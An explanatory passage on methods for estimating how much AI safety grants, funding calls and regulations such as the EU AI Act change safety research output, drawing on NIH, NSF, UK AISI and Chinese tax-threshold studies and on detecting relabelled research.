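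Suppose 10 percent of each group's papers are about safety before a funding call. Afterwards the figure is 18 percent for both funded and rejected applicants, and 12 percent for people who didn't apply. Comparing funded with rejected applicants gives an effect of zero, while comparing applicants with non-applicants gives 6 percentage points. The first result could mean that grants don't matter, or that writing a proposal gave all the applicants new ideas and collaborators. The second could mean that the call changed people's plans, or that the applicants were already turning to safety. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have fully separated these explanations.

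Economists can sometimes use a quirk in how a funder makes decisions to estimate the effect of its funding. Myers's slides describe Azoulay and colleagues' study of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where reviewers score each application but funding depends on its rank, so an application can win or lose partly because of the others in its group. The study used the resulting "windfall" funding to estimate that $10 million produced 2.3 more patents by private companies. Half of the patents that came from additional funding were for diseases other than the intended one. Safety grants could likewise have much of their effect outside safety.

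To calculate an elasticity from a clean comparison, economists also need to know how much the grant added to each group's budget. If winners publish 15 percent more safety papers than near misses, and the grant raises the winners' total research budgets by 30 percent, the elasticity is ln 1.15 / ln 1.30, or about 0.53. The elasticity for the whole field could be lower than this figure for individual groups, for example if the winners hired their extra staff from other safety groups.

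### Researchers near to and far from a call

The second design doesn't require a list of rejected applicants. Its best model is *The Elasticity of Science*, in which Myers studied how NIH-funded scientists choose topics. NIH lets most applicants propose their own topics, but it sometimes reserves money for a particular one and publishes a request for applications. Some scientists already do almost exactly the work requested, while others would need new equipment and skills. Myers used their decisions about whether to apply to estimate how much money it takes to move scientists to a topic further from their own.

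To measure that distance, Myers used an algorithm that scores how similar two biomedical texts are:

similarity = sum over topics of (topic's weight in text A × its weight in text B)

A topic has more weight if it appears often in a text and rarely elsewhere. When two topics appear equally often in both texts, a topic with an overall frequency of 1 in 10,000 adds 1,000 times as much to the score as one with a frequency of 1 in 10. In AI, sharing the topic "reward hacking" would add far more to the score than sharing "neural network".

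Myers then modelled the chance that a given scientist applied to a given request:

chance of applying = σ × similarity + φ × money on offer + δ × expected rivals + other factors

The data contain about 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a request, and the scientist applied in roughly one pair in 1,800. A larger pot of money attracts more rivals, which discourages others from applying. To account for this, Myers first predicted each scientist's chance of applying without considering rivals, then added up the predictions for all the other scientists to estimate how many rivals each one could expect. Including rivals in the model made the estimated effect of money 73 to 91 percent larger, depending on how Myers measured similarity.

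The coefficients σ and φ give an exchange rate between distance and money. The percentage change in similarity that a scientist will accept for a one percent change in funding is

elasticity of science = (φ × money on offer) / (σ × similarity)

Myers estimates this elasticity at about 0.1, which means that doubling the money would persuade a scientist to accept work about 7 percent less similar to their own. For example, a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys could easily move on to a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys. They would want expected funding to rise fourfold before choosing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV instead. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) adds that being in the top one percent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

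This 0.1 isn't comparable with the 0.45 in the opening example, because it measures how far one scientist moves rather than how many papers a field produces. A funding call could produce many more safety papers without anyone moving far if enough researchers were already close to the topic.

For AI research, a similarity score could replace the yes-or-no safety label. Under Silva and Oduro's labels, a switch from fooling image classifiers to tricking chatbots counts as a change, but an equally large move within reliability research does not. A similarity score would record both moves without anyone having to decide where safety begins. However, the wording of the funding call would then serve as the definition, so a vaguely worded call would make the measure imprecise. The software would also need adapting to AI. When Myers ran a medical indexing program on the study's own abstract, the program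 classified "elasticity" as the physical property.

The main threat to these estimates is that funders choose topics that are already growing. NIH staff told Myers that they used requests to fill gaps in the agency's research, and Myers found no sign that the requests targeted fashionable topics. NSF's safety call is harder to defend because it came out on 27 February 2023, three months after ChatGPT, when researchers close to the topic had other reasons to move towards it.

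NSF's eligibility rules offer a partial solution. Only American universities and non-profit organisations could apply, but researchers everywhere had heard of ChatGPT. Economists could therefore compare researchers near to and far from the topic in the United States, then do the same elsewhere. With invented figures for the percentage of papers on the call's topic:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
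| United States, near | 10% | 18% | +8 points |
| United States, far | 1% | 2% | +1 point |
| Elsewhere, near | 10% | 15% | +5 points |
| Elsewhere, far | 1% | 2% | +1 point |

Nearby American researchers gained 7 points more than distant ones. Outside the US, where researchers received no NSF money, the gap was 4 points, so the call's estimated effect is the remaining 3 points. This estimate would still be wrong if something else, such as hiring by American AI companies, had affected nearby American researchers at the same time.

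Myers also had about 140 funding calls to work with, judging by the published figures, and they varied in topic and amount. A study of one AI safety call could estimate the effect of that call, but not how the effect changes with the amount of money.

### Programmes that could supply the data

NSF planned to spend $20 million on its safety programme, half in fiscal year 2023 and half in fiscal year 2024, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. In the first awards, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects.

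NSF's announcement names only the winners. The agency has the other applications and their reviews, but treats the reviews as confidential. Its two partners may see proposals, panel summaries and reviews with the reviewers' names removed, and an economist comparing winners with losers would need similar access. There may also be no sharp cutoff between the two groups, because an NSF programme officer considers the reviews before making a recommendation.

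The programme also shows why the label used to measure a funding call's effect has to match the research the call asks for. NSF excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers, which ETO counts as safety. Only two of the 11 project summaries specifically mention generative AI or AI-based text generation, while many of the others concern robots, vehicles or power systems. The Tracker would probably classify much of that work as reliability. An economist using its safety label could find almost no effect even if every grant produced the research NSF wanted.

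The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is closer to the narrow definition. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the project funds research on how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and on how to design systems that don't try. Economists could compare researchers' earlier papers with that document. UK AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees.

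The size of the treatment is less clear. The British government's announcement of 20 February 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, gives £27 million as the total available through the fund, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and mentions a second round. The project's overview puts the amount already awarded in the first round at over £27 million. UK AISI offers up to £1 million per project, so either account is possible, but economists would need the actual sums awarded.

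A smaller British programme funds work to protect infrastructure and public systems from AI-related risks. UK AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports over 300 applications.

| Programme | Money | Applications | Projects funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, first awards | $10.9 million | – | 11 |
| Alignment Project, first round | Up to about £27 million | Over 800, of which 101 shortlisted | 60 |
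| Systemic safety grants | At most £4 million (calculated) | Over 300 | 20 |

The Alignment Project's shortlist includes only about 41 unsuccessful proposals to compare with the 60 winners, a small sample for a comparison of near misses. If the change in safety's share of a team's papers varied between teams with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the estimated effect would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so economists could detect only a large effect. They could include applicants who missed the shortlist, but these would resemble the winners less.

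Other funding programmes can also bias estimates of a grant's effect. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the launch. The Alignment Project is therefore large enough to matter to the field. The article also mentions Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research funder. A team that the Alignment Project rejects may get money from one of these other sources, which would make the grant's effect look too small.

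To get better data, funders would need to plan for evaluation from the start. IFP, an American think tank, proposes research units inside agencies such as NSF and NIH that would have access to applications and review scores and could run randomised experiments. A safety funder could also draw lots among applications that its reviewers rate equally. The winners and losers would then differ only by chance, although applying might itself lead rejected applicants to change direction.

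### Before and after a law or a sudden event

The simplest version of this design extends an earlier trend and compares the projection with what happened. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The Tracker's safety share grew by about 29 percent a year between 2020 and 2023, and at that rate it would have reached 2.0 percent in 2024. Extending the faster growth between 2022 and 2023 gives 2.4 percent. The actual share was 4.2 percent, which leaves about 2 percentage points unexplained.

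Nobody can calculate from that series how much of the jump ChatGPT caused, because later models, new grants and company hiring all came in the same period, and ChatGPT helped bring some of them about. The Tracker's figures for 2023 also mix work from before and after the release, since authors submitted ICLR 2023 papers in September 2022. It would be better to date papers by when authors first posted or submitted them.

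A comparison group would help economists estimate ChatGPT's effect on research, but ChatGPT affected almost everyone in AI. They could compare researchers who already worked on language with those in computer vision, although vision researchers also took up language models.

No single date separates the periods before and after the European Union's AI Act, because companies had years to prepare for it. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations begin in stages. An economist who used August 2024 as the cutoff would count early preparations as part of the "before" period and underestimate the law's effect.

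Comparing topics might work better than comparing dates. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to address issues such as human oversight, record-keeping and robustness, but has little bearing on the theory of rational agents. If the Act affects research, work on the topics it covers should grow faster than other safety research, especially among authors at companies that sell in Europe. This comparison would miss any general interest in safety that the law created.

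### Companies with different exposure to regulation

A regulation can work like the fuel taxes in the car study, which mattered most to companies that sold in the affected countries. For the AI Act, economists could measure exposure by the percentage of a company's sales that were in Europe before the Commission proposed the law:

change in ln(safety output) = β × European share of sales + change common to all companies + error

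Suppose a company with 40 percent of its sales in Europe increases its safety output by 30 percent, while a company with 10 percent of its sales there increases it by 15 percent. Then β is (ln 1.30 − ln 1.15) / 0.30, or about 0.41. β isn't an elasticity, because a law has no price that can rise by one percent. To calculate an elasticity, economists would have to estimate how much each company's compliance costs had changed.

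A study would need far more companies than the handful that build the most capable models. There are more makers of medical devices and automated vehicles, but their research counts as safety research mainly under broad definitions. Companies also keep some of their research secret, and a law that requires them to document their safety work might lead them to publish more of it. Measured safety research could then rise even if the companies were doing no more of it.

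Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, show how useful a rule with a sharp threshold can be. China cut the income tax rate to 15 percent for companies that spent enough of their revenue on research and development and met several other conditions. The threshold was 5 percent of revenue until a 2008 reform set it at 6 percent for small companies, 4 percent for medium ones and 3 percent for large ones.

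A company that just missed the threshold owed much more tax. For example, a large company with sales of 300 million yuan and profits of 30 million had to report 9 million in research spending to qualify for the 15 percent rate. If it reported only 8 million, it owed 7.5 million in tax at the ordinary post-reform rate of 25 percent, instead of 4.5 million. Reporting one more million in research spending could therefore save it 3 million in tax.

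Unusually many companies reported spending just above the thresholds. Chen and colleagues used foreign-owned companies, which already had low tax rates before 2008, to check that the tax cut had caused this pattern. They estimated that the programme raised reported research spending in 2011 by 25 percent at large companies, 17 percent at medium ones and 10 percent at small ones.

### When researchers rename their work

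Some of that research was ordinary spending that companies had relabelled. Chinese accounting rules class research as an administrative expense, so a company could move other office costs into the research column without faking invoices. Chen and colleagues found that other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the thresholds. Using a model of companies' decisions, they estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported research. The working-paper version, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), revised in 2019, instead gives relabelling's share of the *increase* in reported research, which was 30 percent.

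The difference between those two measures matters a great deal for an elasticity. In the opening example, safety papers went from 100 to 120 when funding rose by 50 percent. The table assumes that there were no renamed papers before the increase:

| Assumption | Genuine safety papers afterwards | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| No renaming | 120 | 0.45 |
| A quarter of the increase is renamed work | 115 | 0.34 |
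| 30 percent of the increase is renamed work | 114 | 0.32 |
| A quarter of the increase is renamed, and papers would have grown by 10 percent anyway | 115 | 0.11 |
| 24.2 percent of all safety papers afterwards are renamed work | 91 | −0.23 |

The Chinese percentages don't apply directly to AI safety, because a tax cut worth millions is a different incentive from a research grant. But researchers can relabel their work by adding a sentence to an abstract, which is easier than moving money between accounts that a tax inspector may check, as a company has to do.

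Funders may even require the new words. NSF told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES", for "safe learning-enabled systems", and to include a section called "Safety Plan". It also tried to keep out renamed capability research by excluding projects that would make systems safer mainly as a by-product of better performance. Its larger projects had to include experiments on a real system. These rules may have stopped some renaming in applications, but they don't control how grant holders describe their other papers.

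The test from China needs changing before anyone applies it to papers. In that test, a drop in a company's other office costs suggests relabelling, because genuine new research gives the company no reason to cut them. But a researcher who really moves into safety also writes fewer papers on other subjects. If an author's reliability papers fall by as much as their safety papers rise, the author may have changed subjects or just relabelled the same work.

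**Methods and citations.** Economists can instead check whether an author's research changed along with the words by scoring the abstract, methods section and reference list separately for similarity to the author's earlier work. If only the abstract has moved towards the funding call, the author has probably just renamed the work. A shift that extends to the experiments, datasets and references is probably real. This test will wrongly flag some people for renaming their work, such as an expert in software verification who applies familiar methods to a new safety problem. Authors can also evade it by adding a few safety papers to their reference lists. Citations *from* established safety researchers are harder to manipulate, but they take years to accumulate.

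Preprint servers keep old versions of papers. If an abstract first mentions safety in a version posted after a funding call, but the experiments are unchanged, that is fairly direct evidence that researchers renamed existing work as safety research. Timing can also help identify renaming in new papers. A jump in safety papers within weeks of a call is unlikely to come from new projects, since most take months.

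Researchers could run the classifier on each paper again after removing the sentences about motivation and any distinctive phrases from the funding call. If a paper loses its safety label, the label depended on that wording. This check is especially important for similarity scores like Myers's, which give rare terms so much weight that an author could raise a score by copying a few phrases. Acknowledgements would also have to be removed, because NSF's required wording would reveal the funder to a labeller.

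**A pile-up at the threshold.** If grants or rules depend on a score, economists can look for more cases than expected just above the pass mark, as Chen and colleagues did. The AI Futures Project's proposal that companies devote perhaps 25 percent of their computing power to safety would create such a threshold. If many companies reported 25 or 26 percent and hardly any reported 23 or 24, auditors could check whether the extra safety computing came from new projects or from old ones relabeled as safety.

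The best policy can also depend on auditing. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, a steady tax credit encouraged research more cheaply than a threshold when companies had little incentive to relabel. When companies did relabel, a threshold could do better because the authorities could concentrate their checks on fewer companies. A safety funder with a small staff might likewise get more genuine research by closely monitoring a few grants than by paying a small bonus for every paper labelled safety.
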